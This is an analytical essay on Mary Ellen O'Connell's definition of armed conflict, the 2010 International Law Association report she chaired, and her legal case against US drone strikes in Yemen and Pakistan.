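# Mary Ellen O'Connell's definition of armed conflict and her legal case against drone strikes

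## Why the existence of an armed conflict decides who may be killed (2001–2005)

Mary Ellen O'Connell is an American professor of international law who has taught at the University of Notre Dame since 2005. According to her curriculum vitae (O'Connell, 2024), she spent three years in the 1990s teaching military professionals at the Marshall Center, a security-studies institute in Germany. She mainly studies the law on when states may use force, and during the 2000s she became one of the most persistent legal critics of American drone strikes.

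O'Connell argues that a government may kill a person deliberately and without warning only in an armed conflict, the legal term that has largely replaced "war". An armed conflict exists only where organized armed groups are fighting each other with some intensity. Whether one exists is a question of fact, so a president cannot create one by declaring it. The University of Notre Dame's *New book edited by ND international law expert defines war* argues that without such a definition, governments could call themselves at war to excuse killings and detentions that the law would otherwise forbid.

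### Two sets of rules on killing

In peacetime, a law-enforcement standard governs killing by the state. It rests on the right to life in human rights treaties, above all the International Covenant on Civil and Political Rights. Its most detailed wording is in the Basic Principles on the Use of Force and Firearms, which a United Nations congress on crime adopted in Havana in 1990. The Basic Principles are not a treaty, but police forces in much of the world have adopted them.

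*To Kill or Capture Suspects in the Global War on Terror* (O'Connell, 2003) reproduces Article 9 of the Basic Principles in full. Under Article 9, an officer may use a firearm only when milder means are insufficient, and only to defend someone against an imminent threat of death or serious injury, to prevent a grave crime that threatens life, or to arrest a person who poses such a danger and resists, or stop that person escaping. The article is stricter about shooting to kill, which it allows only when "strictly unavoidable in order to protect life". Article 10 also requires officers to give a clear warning, unless doing so would endanger someone or be plainly pointless.

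In an armed conflict, most of this gives way to international humanitarian law, the rules on how fighting is conducted and whom it may target. A soldier may kill an enemy fighter who is asleep or retreating, but not one who has surrendered or is too badly hurt to fight on. Members of the regular forces cannot be prosecuted for killing within the rules, a protection that O'Connell calls combat immunity. The International Court of Justice held in 1996 that the human right to life still applies in wartime, but that the law of armed conflict determines which killings count as arbitrary.

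Belligerent rights are powers that a state has only in armed conflict. They include killing without warning, detaining enemy fighters without trial, and seizing cargo on the high seas.

Suppose intelligence officers believe that a man plans bombings for an armed group. He is driving down an empty road with some companions, nobody is shooting, and an armed drone is overhead. Under the law-enforcement standard, the officers have to consider what threat he poses and whether a roadblock or a raid could stop him. They may not kill him just because they believe he belongs to the group. If he draws a gun on the people arresting him, they may shoot. If he runs, they may shoot to kill only if there is no other way to protect someone's life. The same rules protect each of his companions.

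If the same man were in the car during an armed conflict, as a fighter for one side, the drone's crew could fire the same missile at once, without warning him or trying to arrest him. They would still have to consider whether he really is a fighter, who the others are and, if the others are civilians, whether their deaths would be excessive compared with the military gain.

### Force, conflict and conduct

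Arguments about drone strikes often run together three questions that the law keeps apart.

The first legal question about a drone strike is whether a state may resort to force at all. Article 2(4) of the UN Charter bans force between states, except when the Security Council authorizes it or a state acts in self-defence under Article 51 after an "armed attack". A government may also invite foreign forces onto its territory. The second, separate question is whether an armed conflict exists, which determines which rules on killing apply. The third is whether those who carried out the particular strike were entitled to fight, aimed at a lawful target, and kept harm to civilians within legal limits.

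A state can be entitled to use force in a real armed conflict and still carry out an unlawful strike. On 4 February 2002 a CIA drone fired a missile at three men in a cave complex in south-eastern Afghanistan. O'Connell thought that the United States could lawfully use force in the country because the attacks of 11 September 2001 were an armed attack, and the Taliban, then Afghanistan's de facto government, had worked so closely with al-Qaeda that Afghanistan was legally responsible. She also thought that an armed conflict clearly existed from 7 October 2001, when the American campaign began. But she doubted that the strike itself was lawful. CIA officers are not regular soldiers, and to qualify as lawful combatants they would have to carry their weapons openly, which someone flying a drone by remote control hardly does. A drone also cannot detect an enemy's attempt to surrender.

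In the Philippines, government troops were fighting the Abu Sayyaf group, so an armed conflict existed, but American forces could join it only with the government's permission.

The four Geneva Conventions of 1949 share several articles word for word. Two of these use the term "armed conflict" without defining it. Common Article 2 covers "all cases of declared war or of any other armed conflict" between states that have joined, and Common Article 3 sets minimum rules for armed conflicts that are not international, such as civil wars. According to the official commentary by the International Committee of the Red Cross, which works to uphold humanitarian law, the drafters chose the broad phrase deliberately so that no government could escape its duties by denying that it was at war.

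For the next half-century, the usual problem was indeed that governments denied the existence of armed conflicts. Admitting to one at home meant admitting a loss of control, and perhaps giving rebels some standing. The International Law Association's *Final Report on the Meaning of Armed Conflict in International Law* (2010), by a committee that O'Connell chaired, gives Russia's position on Chechnya in the 1990s as an example. Few people pressed for a definition while governments were content to hold themselves to peacetime rules.

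### The claim of a global war

On 20 September 2001, nine days after the 11 September attacks, President George W. Bush told Congress that the "war on terror" would not end until the United States had defeated every terrorist group able to strike across the world. His military order of 13 November stated that terrorist attacks had "created a state of armed conflict". On that basis, his administration claimed belligerent rights to kill enemy fighters without warning, hold them without trial, search ships at sea and seize their cargo.

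The claim had no obvious geographical limit. A Pentagon lawyer said in late 2002 that the United States could target international terrorists and their supporters "around the world" without warning. Anthony Dworkin, who reported those views, wrote that on this reasoning an al-Qaeda member in the streets of Hamburg could be a lawful target. In a February 2003 talk at Case Western Reserve University in Cleveland, O'Connell pointed out that the claim also covered Cleveland, including the university campus.

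In the American view, armed conflict attaches to people and travels with them, so a member of al-Qaeda is a target in any country. O'Connell ties armed conflict to fighting, so a man who drives away from the fighting regains the protection of peacetime law. Rona (2005), in *Interesting Times for International Humanitarian Law*, also rejected a single worldwide war. Writing from the International Committee of the Red Cross, he held that humanitarian law applies only in armed conflict and that the war on terror sometimes amounts to one and sometimes does not. His position requires judging each situation separately, which the American claim made unnecessary.

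### The strike in Yemen

On 3 November 2002, in the first strike to test the claim away from a recognized battlefield, a Predator drone fired Hellfire missiles at a car in a thinly populated part of Yemen and killed all six men inside. American officials described one as a suspected al-Qaeda "lieutenant", and another was an American citizen in his early twenties. CIA officers based in Djibouti flew the drone. The Air Force normally operated such aircraft, but it had legal worries about this operation, according to O'Connell's *Unlawful Killing with Combat Drones* (2010).

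Asma Jahangir, the UN's special rapporteur on extrajudicial executions, wrote to both governments on 15 November. Yemen replied that the six had taken part in attacks on the American warship USS Cole and a French tanker, that it had tried several times to arrest them and failed, and that they would have had a fair trial if they had come forward. In her report to the UN Commission on Human Rights (2003), Jahangir called the strike "a clear case of extrajudicial killing". Yemen had reportedly approved it, which she thought made matters worse because it set a precedent for execution "by consent of Government". A government's consent can prevent a foreign strike from violating its sovereignty, but it cannot waive the right to life of the people in the car.

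In her three paragraphs on the case, however, Jahangir did not discuss whether an armed conflict existed, and the American reply depended on that question. In the US State Department's *RESPONSE TO UNHCHR SR REPORT ON YEMEN INCIDENT OF 3 NOV 2002* (2003), sent that April, officials declined to comment on the facts. They argued that the United States was in an armed conflict with al-Qaeda, that the law of war therefore decided whether a killing was arbitrary, and that a human rights rapporteur had no competence over it. They wrote that enemy combatants may be attacked unless they have surrendered or are out of the fight. O'Connell would accept that rule, but she denied that anything in Yemen had made it apply.

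The State Department offered two kinds of evidence for an armed conflict. It first cited Security Council Resolution 1368 and NATO's decision to treat 11 September as an attack on all its members. These support an American right of self-defence but don't show that anyone was fighting in Yemen fourteen months later. The department's list of al-Qaeda attacks is more relevant: the Bali nightclub bombing, which killed nearly 200 people, a hotel bombing in Mombasa that killed 15, and a car bomb at the American consulate in Karachi that killed 12. The officials argued that violence on this scale far exceeded crime. But their argument requires counting attacks months apart in different countries, some by groups only linked to al-Qaeda, as a single armed conflict, and then extending that conflict to a road in Yemen where no battle was under way.

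The officials also argued that if this was not an armed conflict, an armed group could wage war on a state while the law prevented that state "from defending itself". O'Connell answered that states have other defences. They can fight a government that is responsible for an attack, as in Afghanistan, and they can use the police. In *Law, Not War*, O'Connell (2005) held up Britain as the model, praising the British for declining to declare war after the London bombings of July 2005, a restraint she traced to their long experience with the IRA. The case for relying on police is harder to make in Yemen than in London, because the Yemeni government said it had already tried and failed to arrest these men.

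O'Connell's own conclusion, based on conditions in Yemen, was that there was no armed conflict there in November 2002. The country's civil war had ended in 1994. When bombers struck the USS Cole in 2000, the United States sent FBI agents, who worked with the Yemeni authorities by ordinary police methods, and little had changed by November 2002. Without an armed conflict, those who carried out the strike had no combat immunity and had to try to arrest the suspects, which an unmanned drone cannot do. This point is stronger than the objection that a drone cannot give a warning, because Article 10 lets officers omit warnings in some circumstances, whereas nothing in Article 9 lets them kill on suspicion of membership.

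O'Connell's argument about consent is weaker. She saw signs that the administration did not really believe in its global war, because it had apparently sought Yemen's consent and it deferred to the Philippines over the use of American troops there. In a global war, she reasoned, it would need nobody's permission. But consent bears on whether one state may use force on another's territory, so a government could sincerely believe itself in an armed conflict with al-Qaeda and still ask before firing missiles into a friendly country.

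O'Connell acknowledged that although Amnesty International had condemned the strike, she had seen no report of any government protesting. Silence matters in international law because customary rules develop from what states do and what other states accept as lawful. She suspected that many governments had given the United States the benefit of the doubt because of Yemen's consent and the lawlessness there, and she refused to read their silence as approval of killing suspects anywhere at any time. Her explanation is plausible, but the governments gave no reasons, and their silence could also have meant approval of such killings.

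In the 2003 speech, O'Connell called Yemen a "tough case" for which she could construct some defence. She took a firmer position in her 2004 chapter "Ad Hoc War". As she later summarized it, the strike was unlawful because it was military force used outside an armed conflict.

### The mandate of May 2005

That conclusion depended on a definition of armed conflict, which no treaty supplied. The best-known definition came from a war crimes tribunal's 1995 *Tadić* decision, which a government could dismiss as one court's opinion. In May 2005 the executive committee of the International Law Association approved a new Use of Force Committee to report on the meaning of war, or armed conflict, in international law. The stated reason was the American claim to be in a global war.

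The association is a private society of international lawyers, founded in Brussels in 1873 and independent of governments and the United Nations. Its reports are not binding, but an international court would treat them as scholarship, which judges may use to work out what the law is. The committee therefore could not impose a definition, only look for evidence that states already shared one in their treaties, their conduct and the rulings of their courts. By the time it finished, it had 17 members from 13 countries. Most were academics; one exception was Sir Michael Wood, a former legal adviser to the British Foreign Office.

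O'Connell had already published her own position on Yemen when she became the committee's chair. A hostile account, New Paradigms Forum's *Assessing the Bush-Obama doctrine of “global” counter-terror “war”*, calls the members "the unhappy law professors" and notes that they received their assignment after Bush's re-election. The implied suspicion of politics is reasonable, since the committee openly gave American policy as its motive, but we can't judge from that whether the evidence it then collected was sound.

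## How the 2010 report defined armed conflict (2005–2010)

The Use of Force Committee presented a work plan in Toronto in June 2006 and held its first drafting session in Berlin that December. It intended to finish in 2008, according to the International Law Association's *Use of Force* page, but the final report took two years longer. In September 2007 the members held a conference at Notre Dame, where soldiers, war correspondents, military historians, political scientists, ethicists and peace researchers explained what their fields mean by armed conflict. The committee found Peter Wallensteen's talk, which drew on a large database of conflicts at Uppsala University in Sweden, particularly helpful. Researchers who count wars need a fixed cut-off, often 25 battle-related deaths, but the committee eventually decided that the law contains no such number.

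*Initial report on the Meaning of Armed Conflict in International Law* (O'Connell and Gardam, 2008) set out the committee's findings for the association's conference in Rio de Janeiro. Judith Gardam, an Australian professor, was the committee's rapporteur. The association's members received the report favourably but asked the committee to stress that some human rights continue to apply during armed conflict. The committee promised more detail on organization and intensity, and at least some discussion of when armed conflicts begin and end and how far they extend.

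O'Connell publicized the initial report in a short article, "Defining Armed Conflict", in the *Journal of Conflict and Security Law*. Christopher Ford, a former State Department official, quoted and attacked the article on New Paradigms Forum in July 2009. According to Ford, O'Connell applied the committee's definition directly to American policy and called the claim of a global war "unjustifiable" because only the fighting in Afghanistan and Iraq was intense enough. She also disclosed that some members thought a significant one-sided attack could start an armed conflict, while others thought none began until the victim fought back.

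### Inferring a rule from practice

The committee looked for a rule of customary international law, which exists only where states behave consistently because they believe the law requires it. Court decisions and scholarship are secondary evidence of what the rule is. The committee collected evidence dating from mid-1945 to mid-2010. It started with the UN Charter because a declaration of war no longer settled the legal question once the Charter was adopted.

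Governments seldom announce whether a clash is an armed conflict, so the International Law Association committee had to look elsewhere. It could use a classification by a court or another authoritative body. If there was none, it looked at whether the parties applied humanitarian law, whether the Red Cross or the Security Council became involved, and what officials, scholars and journalists called the fighting. In 1961, for example, a Danish fisheries vessel fired on a British trawler, the *Red Crusader*, and a British warship escorted both to port. An official inquiry found that the Danes had used excessive force, but did not indicate that it considered the episode an armed conflict. In 1981 American jets shot down Libyan aircraft over the Gulf of Sidra, and scholars classed that as an incident rather than an armed conflict.

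Much of this evidence is the silence of states that exchange fire without using the words "armed conflict". Two of the committee's members, Noam Lubell and Sir Michael Wood, later ran the association's second committee on the use of force. In *The ILA's 2018 report on aggression and the use of force*, they quote the second committee's warning that a state's failure to allege a breach of the Charter "may simply indicate a political decision". The warning concerned the ban on force in Article 2(4), but it applies equally here. A government that wants to calm a border has good reason to speak of an "incident" whatever it thinks the law is. The 2010 committee knew that governments had often denied being in armed conflicts for political reasons, so it needed evidence beyond their silence.

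### The signs of organization and intensity

Judges had already used both criteria. In 1995 Duško Tadić, a Bosnian Serb facing war crimes charges, challenged the jurisdiction of the International Criminal Tribunal for the former Yugoslavia, and its appeal judges had to define armed conflict. They held that any resort to armed force between states is an armed conflict, but they required "protracted armed violence" when organized armed groups fight a government or each other inside a state. Lawyers call fighting between states an international armed conflict, and they usually call fighting that involves an armed group on at least one side a non-international armed conflict.

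The judges in *Tadić* mentioned organization and protracted violence only for non-international conflicts, but the committee concluded that every armed conflict requires organized groups and fighting of some intensity. The judges gave this view some support when they said that the fighting in Yugoslavia exceeded "the intensity requirements applicable to both international and internal armed conflicts". However, in *Mucić* (1998) other judges at the same tribunal held that armed force between states is enough by itself for an armed conflict to exist.

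Later trials turned the two criteria into lists of signs. In 2008 the tribunal's judges considered them at length in *Haradinaj*, which concerned Kosovo, and *Boškoski*, which concerned Macedonia. For organization, the committee drew mainly on these and similar cases to list:

- a command structure, with leaders who control the members and enforce rules
- recruitment and military training
- an organized supply of weapons and equipment
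- a communications network
- space to rest.

The judges in *Boškoski* also asked whether a group could speak with one voice, for instance in negotiating a ceasefire. A group doesn't need to show every sign of organisation. In *Limaj* (2005) the judges required only "some degree of organisation" and found it in the Kosovo Liberation Army, whose general staff appointed zone commanders, gave orders to units and issued public statements. The group had also begun to introduce disciplinary rules and a military police.

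For intensity, the committee listed:

- the number of fighters
- the type and quantity of weapons
- how long the fighting lasts and how much territory it covers
- casualties, destruction of property and the number of people who flee
- efforts by the Security Council or others to arrange a ceasefire.

A high level of one sign can offset a low level of another. The 1969 war between El Salvador and Honduras lasted only four days, but the armies used tanks, aircraft and heavy artillery, about 3,000 people died and 300,000 fled their homes. The judges in *Haradinaj* reasoned similarly about non-international conflicts, taking "protracted" to refer more to the intensity of the violence than to its duration. Less intense fighting can also qualify if it lasts long enough. The committee gave no formula for weighing the signs against each other, so anyone applying the test has to compare new cases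 with old ones.

### Cases near the threshold

The smallest armed conflict the committee found was a thirty-hour battle at an Argentine army base in 1989. Armed militants attacked the base and the government sent troops to retake it. In *Abella v Argentina* (1997), the Inter-American Commission on Human Rights held that this was an armed conflict. It relied on the level of violence, the direct involvement of the armed forces, and the fact that the attackers had planned and coordinated a military operation against a military target. The violence was intense enough to outweigh the battle's duration, which was very short for a non-international conflict.

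A naval clash between North and South Korea in 2002 fell below the threshold for armed conflict, although the two sides exchanged fire for 21 minutes, a patrol boat sank and four South Korean sailors died. Both navies were organized, so only the intensity of the fighting was in doubt. Contemporary descriptions included "clash", "border incursion" and "armed provocation", and nobody reported the fighting to the Security Council.

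In October 2008, Thai and Cambodian soldiers fought with rifles and rockets for about an hour near the temple of Preah Vihear, on their disputed border. The fighting killed two Cambodian soldiers and wounded nine soldiers from the two armies. A five-minute exchange in April 2009 killed two Thai soldiers. Neither government called the clashes an armed conflict, nor did the committee.

The committee concluded that there was no armed conflict in Mexico as of early 2010, although the army had been fighting drug gangs since 2006 and the committee described the gangs as well financed and well armed. Mexican forces followed law-enforcement rules, there was no sign that they were holding prisoners without trial until the end of hostilities, and the gangs were protecting their criminal business. The committee wrote that a non-international armed conflict could arise in Mexico if the gangs began to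 fight for the right to govern.

This reasoning does not fit the committee's definition, because the committee says elsewhere in the report that political goals are not essential to an armed conflict. The rules that Mexican soldiers followed are evidence of how their government saw the violence, but the existence of an armed conflict is supposed to depend on facts. To exclude Mexico on the two criteria, the committee had to show that the gangs lacked military organization or that the fighting was not intense enough. It offered little beyond the observation that criminals do not usually organize to fight an army. This left open whether fighting with drug gangs can be an armed conflict, a question that became important in 2025, when the American government began to treat drug cartels as parties to one.

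In November 2008, terrorists based in Pakistan attacked several sites in Mumbai and killed 174 people. The committee classed the attacks as crimes because states responded with police methods and, within a year, civil trials were under way in both India and Pakistan. But the attackers had planned and coordinated the attack, as the militants in Argentina had, and the violence in Mumbai lasted longer. The militants in Argentina attacked an army base, whereas those in Mumbai mostly attacked civilians. That may be a good reason to distinguish the cases, but it is not one of the committee's signs of intensity. The committee relied on how governments responded, which is proper evidence of custom but makes the test less objective than it appears from the list of signs.

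### The Red Cross and the first shot

The main objection to the committee's definition comes from the International Committee of the Red Cross (ICRC) and concerns fighting between states. The two bodies largely agree on non-international conflicts. The ICRC's *How is the term "armed conflict" defined in international humanitarian law?* (2024) applies the same criteria of organization and intensity to them, and describes a single use of force as extremely unlikely to be intense enough.

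The ICRC requires no particular level of intensity for an armed conflict between states. In its 1952 commentary on the Geneva Conventions, it treated the length of the fighting and the number of deaths as irrelevant. In the 2024 paper, it still holds that a minor skirmish or a one-sided attack can start an international armed conflict. It makes an exception for mistakes and for some police work at sea, such as a coast guard's attempt to board a foreign vessel over illegal fishing. That exception could account for the *Red Crusader*, so the case doesn't help much in choosing between the two views. The Korean and Thai–Cambodian clashes are better evidence for the committee's view, since the ICRC would count both as armed conflicts unless they began by mistake.

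One humanitarian reason for a low threshold is that it protects prisoners sooner. Suppose two border patrols exchange a few shots and one soldier is captured. In an international armed conflict, he would be a prisoner of war, and the ICRC would have a right to visit him. If armed conflict begins only when the fighting becomes intense, he may lack that protection in the first days, when it could matter most. But a low threshold also has a drawback, because the law that protects him allows both armies to kill each other's soldiers without warning.

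In her 2008 article, O'Connell attributed the ICRC's position to "policy" rather than to what the Conventions require. The 2010 report contains better replies to that position. The committee found little evidence that states apply the Conventions without fighting of some intensity. It also noted that in a 2008 paper the ICRC had replaced "any engagement" with "resort to armed force" and left out an earlier statement that duration and intensity do not matter. These changes looked like a possible retreat from the ICRC's position, but in 2024 the ICRC expressly rejected an intensity requirement for international conflicts.

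The committee's most ambitious reply was that humanitarian law can apply by analogy where there is no armed conflict. On 26 March 2010 the South Korean warship *Cheonan* sank near the disputed sea boundary with North Korea, killing 46 sailors. South Korea concluded that a North Korean torpedo had sunk it but did not respond with force, so in the committee's view there was no exchange of fighting and no armed conflict. If the South Korean account was correct, North Korea's leaders had seriously violated international law by ordering the attack. But the submarine's crew might have a defence under humanitarian law if they believed in good faith that they were obeying a lawful order to attack a military target.

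The committee would extend the same approach to soldiers captured in peacetime. It reasoned that military law normally governs a soldier's conduct, so humanitarian law is the closest set of rules for other states to apply. It gave the example of an American pilot whom Syrian forces shot down over Lebanon in the 1980s. American officials at first said he was entitled to be treated as a prisoner of war, but President Ronald Reagan then doubted this because neither country had declared war.

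Applying the Third Geneva Convention by analogy gives detainees little protection if the captor does not accept the analogy. In 2007 Iran detained the crew of a small British naval vessel and showed them on television. A spokesperson for the British prime minister said that this violated the Convention, but Britain took no official position on whether the Convention applied. Iran treated the case as illegal entry and suggested that it might put the crew on trial. The committee acknowledged that peacetime human rights law appears to offer no similar protection from public display. Under the ICRC's approach, Britain could have argued that the Convention bound Iran if the seizure was a hostile act. Under the committee's approach, Britain could only have asked Iran to follow the Convention voluntarily.

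The analogy also creates a problem for O'Connell's argument that combat immunity exists only in an armed conflict, because the committee would let the submarine's crew use humanitarian law to justify killing 46 people outside one. The committee limited the problem by confining the defence to members of the armed forces and denying it to the leaders who gave the order, so CIA officers could not use it. But an Air Force pilot who carried out a drone strike in good faith could try the same defence, even if the strike was unlawful.

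### How far an armed conflict extends

The committee reasoned that if an armed conflict consists of intense fighting between organized groups, it extends only to the territory where that fighting occurs. O'Connell had already written in *Combatants and the Combat Zone* (2009) that groups which meet the criteria "are associated with territory". The committee was more cautious, expecting most groups to control enough territory to organize themselves but not requiring it.

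The committee called its research on geographical scope preliminary and said the subject needed thorough study. It stated that governments rarely recognize an armed conflict beyond the zone of intense fighting, and cited the British jurist Christopher Greenwood, who had written that a state at war cannot assume it is free to attack its enemy anywhere. But Greenwood was discussing how far self-defence allows a state to widen the fighting. That question belongs to the law on resort to force, and answering it does not settle which rules on killing apply in a particular place.

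A British case gives the geographical claim some further support. In January 2008 an immigration tribunal found that Somalia's armed conflict was taking place in Mogadishu, and that people from elsewhere in the country could not claim asylum because of it. But the tribunal also distinguished the zone of actual conflict from the area in which humanitarian law applies. The following year the Court of Appeal held that judges should not rely on humanitarian law to define armed conflict in asylum cases, so the decision is a weak precedent for the law on killing.

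The judges in *Tadić* had taken a wider view, holding that humanitarian law applies throughout the territory of warring states and, in a non-international conflict, throughout the territory that a party controls, "whether or not actual combat takes place there". The committee quoted this passage in a footnote and accepted that humanitarian law may extend beyond the fighting for some purposes, such as punishing war crimes committed at a distance. It did not establish whether the right to kill without warning extends as far. On the *Tadić* approach, a fighter driving through a quiet district that his group controls might still be a lawful target, but the approach would not make an al-Qaeda member in Hamburg a lawful target, because al-Qaeda controls no territory there.

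### Ford's critique and the report's authority

Ford published his critique a year before the final report, so he was responding to the committee's earlier work. He complained that O'Connell dismissed the ICRC's view as policy while relying on governments whose positions were just as political. He cited El Salvador and Sri Lanka as countries that had denied being in armed conflicts when they plainly were, and asked why false denials should count as evidence of a high threshold. The committee could reply that it judged internal wars by their facts and also drew its threshold from smaller clashes. Even so, Ford's objection concerned the same weakness as the later warning about political silence.

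He also objected that the committee had compared the United States with governments fighting rebels at home, when al-Qaeda was attacking from abroad. He thought Israel's attacks on armed groups outside its territory were a better comparison, as were South African and Rhodesian raids on guerrilla bases in neighbouring countries. These examples show that states have used military force across borders against armed groups, but not that other governments accepted the practice as lawful. The Security Council condemned several of the South African raids. The Israeli example is stronger because Israel's Supreme Court held in 2006 that the country was in a continuous armed conflict with terrorist organizations, a ruling the committee discussed in its final report. But the court relied above all on the number of deaths on both sides, which fits the intensity criterion better than the idea of a conflict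 without geographical limits.

Ford asked why intensity should be measured country by country. On his reading of the committee's work, a group could carry out several attacks as deadly as those of 11 September, each in a different state, and there might still be no armed conflict. The final report lists the territorial extent of fighting as a sign of intensity, but it does not explain when attacks in separate countries belong to the same armed conflict.

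Ford's argument about Afghanistan is less successful. He thought that the United States could have acted in self-defence there only if the 11 September attacks had already created an armed conflict that included Afghanistan. But self-defence requires an armed attack, not an existing armed conflict, so the United States could have had a right to use force in Afghanistan before the conflict there began.

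The association adopted the final report at its conference in The Hague in 2010. The report is not binding, so its persuasiveness depends on its evidence. Its account of non-international conflicts is well supported, because the ICRC and several international tribunals apply the same two criteria. A court would have much less reason to rely on the report's geographical claim, which the committee had marked for further research.

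## The case against drone strikes in Pakistan (2009–2013)

American drones began attacking suspected militants in Pakistan's tribal areas, along the Afghan border, in 2004. The strikes became much more frequent in 2008 and increased further after Barack Obama became president in January 2009. The CIA ran the campaign in secret, although its director, Leon Panetta, publicly called the strikes "the only game in town" for disrupting al-Qaeda's leadership. In *Unlawful Killing with Combat Drones*, O'Connell used her definition of armed conflict to argue that the strikes from 2004 to 2009 were unlawful. She finished the final draft in July 2010, a month before the International Law Association adopted her committee's final report, so she relied on the committee's initial report of 2008.

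### Why a missile needs an armed conflict

O'Connell's argument starts with the missiles that drones fire. Police officers carry handguns and rifles but not missiles, which do not fit the law-enforcement standard because a drone's crew cannot warn or arrest the person they are aiming at, and a missile is likely to kill anyone nearby. O'Connell infers that missiles are battlefield weapons, lawful only in an armed conflict. By her definition, there was no armed conflict in Pakistan before spring 2009. If she is right, every American strike there in the first five years was unlawful, regardless of whom it hit.

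This reasoning applies whether or not an aircraft has a pilot. O'Connell (2010), in *The International Law of Drones*, accepts that police may use drones for surveillance, and could use armed drones that carried rifles or other police weapons. The reasoning also applies whether soldiers or police officers do the shooting. In April 2009 US Navy snipers killed three Somali pirates after their commander judged that the pirates' hostage, Captain Richard Phillips, was in immediate danger. She treats the shooting as law enforcement, and says that nobody could have done it with a missile.

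In *Lawful Use of Combat Drones*, her written testimony to Congress that April, O'Connell (2010) called restricting drones to the battlefield "the most important single rule governing their use". By November she had qualified the rule in her note on the law of drones, allowing a state to use battlefield weapons before an armed conflict exists if it is beginning to defend itself against an armed attack, or if the Security Council has authorized force. Without that exception, a state could not lawfully fire its first missile in self-defence. But the exception makes part of her case depend on whether the United States had a right of self-defence in Pakistan, which cannot be determined from her definition of armed conflict.

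Her factual premise, that there was no armed conflict in Pakistan before spring 2009, is also open to challenge. That spring, Taliban militants tried to take over Buner, a district in north-western Pakistan, and the army drove them back. O'Connell accepts that this was plainly an armed conflict. For the earlier period, she relied mainly on the government's policy of seeking stability by peaceful means. But her definition depends on the fighting itself, and she did not check earlier clashes against her committee's signs of intensity. The army's August 2008 offensive in the tribal district of Bajaur, for example, was probably an armed conflict by those signs, since the army used jets and helicopter gunships and hundreds of thousands of people fled.

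### What Pakistan could consent to

O'Connell does not think Pakistan's permission could have made the earlier strikes lawful. Human rights law limits a government to police methods on its own territory unless an armed group is using significant force against it. A foreign state that comes to help may use only as much force as the government may. So if the Pakistani air force could not lawfully bomb a suspect's house in 2006, Pakistan could not authorize the CIA to do it. O'Connell criticizes another international lawyer, Sean Murphy, for discussing Pakistan's consent at length without first asking what Pakistan was entitled to consent to.

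Jeff Flake, a Republican congressman, tested this reasoning at a hearing on 28 April 2010 (House Committee on Oversight and Government Reform, *Rise of the Drones II*, 2011). He raised the case of the "underwear bomber", who had recently tried to blow up an airliner after training in Yemen, and asked about a strike on the training camp if American intelligence had found the man there and Yemen had given blanket approval for strikes. O'Connell confirmed that the strike would still have been unlawful, because it would not have been part of an armed conflict that Yemen was fighting. She added that law enforcement works against terrorism, which may be true in general but doesn't help much with a camp that the police cannot reach.

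From spring 2009 Pakistan could have invited American forces to join its own campaign, so the question became whether there was evidence that it had. O'Connell found no express public request like those from Afghanistan and Iraq. Pakistan's president had protested against some strikes, but the army or the intelligence service had reportedly helped with others, and the drones apparently flew from Pakistani airfields. She compared this with *Congo v Uganda* (2005), in which the International Court of Justice found that Congo had invited Ugandan troops in and later withdrawn its consent through indirect signals, so Uganda broke the law by staying. In her view, Pakistan's protests could likewise have ended any consent it had given.

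But if indirect signals can end consent, it is not obvious why a government must give consent expressly and in public. Orr (2011), in *Unmanned, Unprecedented, and Unresolved*, treated Pakistan's permission as a fact, citing a report that its intelligence service had chosen some of the targets. More practically, O'Connell argued that the United States would struggle to prove secret consent in court.

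### The strike on Baitullah Mehsud

Once O'Connell accepted that there was an armed conflict in Pakistan, she could no longer object to the use of missiles in itself. Apart from the question of Pakistan's consent, she still objects to the CIA's role and the choice of targets, and these two objections would apply to a strike on any battlefield. Her main example is the strike that killed Baitullah Mehsud, leader of the Pakistani Taliban, in August 2009.

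Mehsud was on the roof of his in-laws' house at night, apparently receiving an intravenous transfusion from his uncle, a medic. The missiles reportedly killed him, his wife, her parents, seven bodyguards and a lieutenant. O'Connell's count of "twelve for one intended target" includes Mehsud, so eleven other people died. The house was in South Waziristan, not Buner. O'Connell's committee tied armed conflict to where fighting occurs, so she could have argued that the conflict did not extend that far. Instead, she analysed the strike under the rules on conduct.

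CIA officers carried out the strike, and O'Connell repeated her objection that they lack combat immunity. Barnidge (2012), in *A Qualified Defense of American Drone Attacks in Northwest Pakistan*, agrees and adds that the Taliban could lawfully target them. But humanitarian law neither forbids civilians from joining the fighting nor protects those who do. He argues that CIA officers risk prosecution under ordinary criminal law, but that their involvement does not make a strike unlawful under humanitarian law. David Glazier, a law professor and former naval officer, told the House Committee on Oversight and Government Reform that the American government was prosecuting detainees at Guantánamo Bay on the theory that fighting without combatant status is a war crime. If that theory was right, he said, the CIA's drone operators were committing war crimes too.

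Humanitarian law also forbids attacks on people left defenceless by sickness or wounds. O'Connell suggested that this rule might have protected Mehsud, but conceded that nobody could tell without knowing his medical condition and that he might still have been giving orders by telephone. Barnidge assumes that Mehsud was discussing military matters with his men, which would have removed any protection. Barnidge has no evidence of this, but his conclusion that Mehsud was not protected is still plausible, since a man on a drip may be well enough to command a militia.

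The other deaths raise the harder question of proportionality, which is whether the expected harm to civilians was excessive for the military gain. O'Connell thought the CIA probably knew little about the other people in the house, and argued that in case of doubt it had to treat them as civilians. She accepted that the bodyguards and the lieutenant might have been lawful targets if fighting was their continuing role in the group. In that case three civilians died with Mehsud, or four if reports of his uncle's death are correct. Barnidge considers that harm proportionate because of Mehsud's importance, though he admits that this is as much an ethical judgment as a legal one. If the bodyguards were civilians, O'Connell's objection is much stronger.

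### Counting the dead

O'Connell's broader claim about proportionality depends on two estimates. In March 2009 the counter-terrorism experts David Kilcullen and Andrew Exum estimated that strikes since 2006 had killed 700 people and only 14 intended targets, a ratio of 50 to 1. That October, Peter Bergen and Katherine Tiedemann of the New America Foundation, a Washington research institute, counted 82 strikes since 2006 and estimated that they had killed 750 to 1,000 people, including about 20 leaders of al-Qaeda, the Taliban and allied groups.

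O'Connell misreported the second estimate. She wrote that the strikes had killed 750 to 1,000 "other persons" in addition to the leaders, but that range included the leaders. Subtracting them leaves roughly 730 to 980 people, so the arithmetical error is small. In the abstract of the chapter's published version, *Killing with Combat Drones* (O'Connell 2012), she describes all of these other people as "unintended victims".

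Her use of the word "unintended" matters more. O'Connell told the House Committee on Oversight and Government Reform that outside an armed conflict "everyone is a civilian", so she separated the people the CIA meant to kill from everyone else who died. By this method, a Taliban gunman killed beside a named leader counts as an unintended victim. That makes sense for the years when, in her view, Pakistan had no armed conflict and the gunman had the same protection as anyone else. But O'Connell also called 50 civilians killed for one suspected combatant "a textbook example" of a disproportionate attack. She was applying a rule of armed conflict, under which some of those 50 people could be lawful targets.

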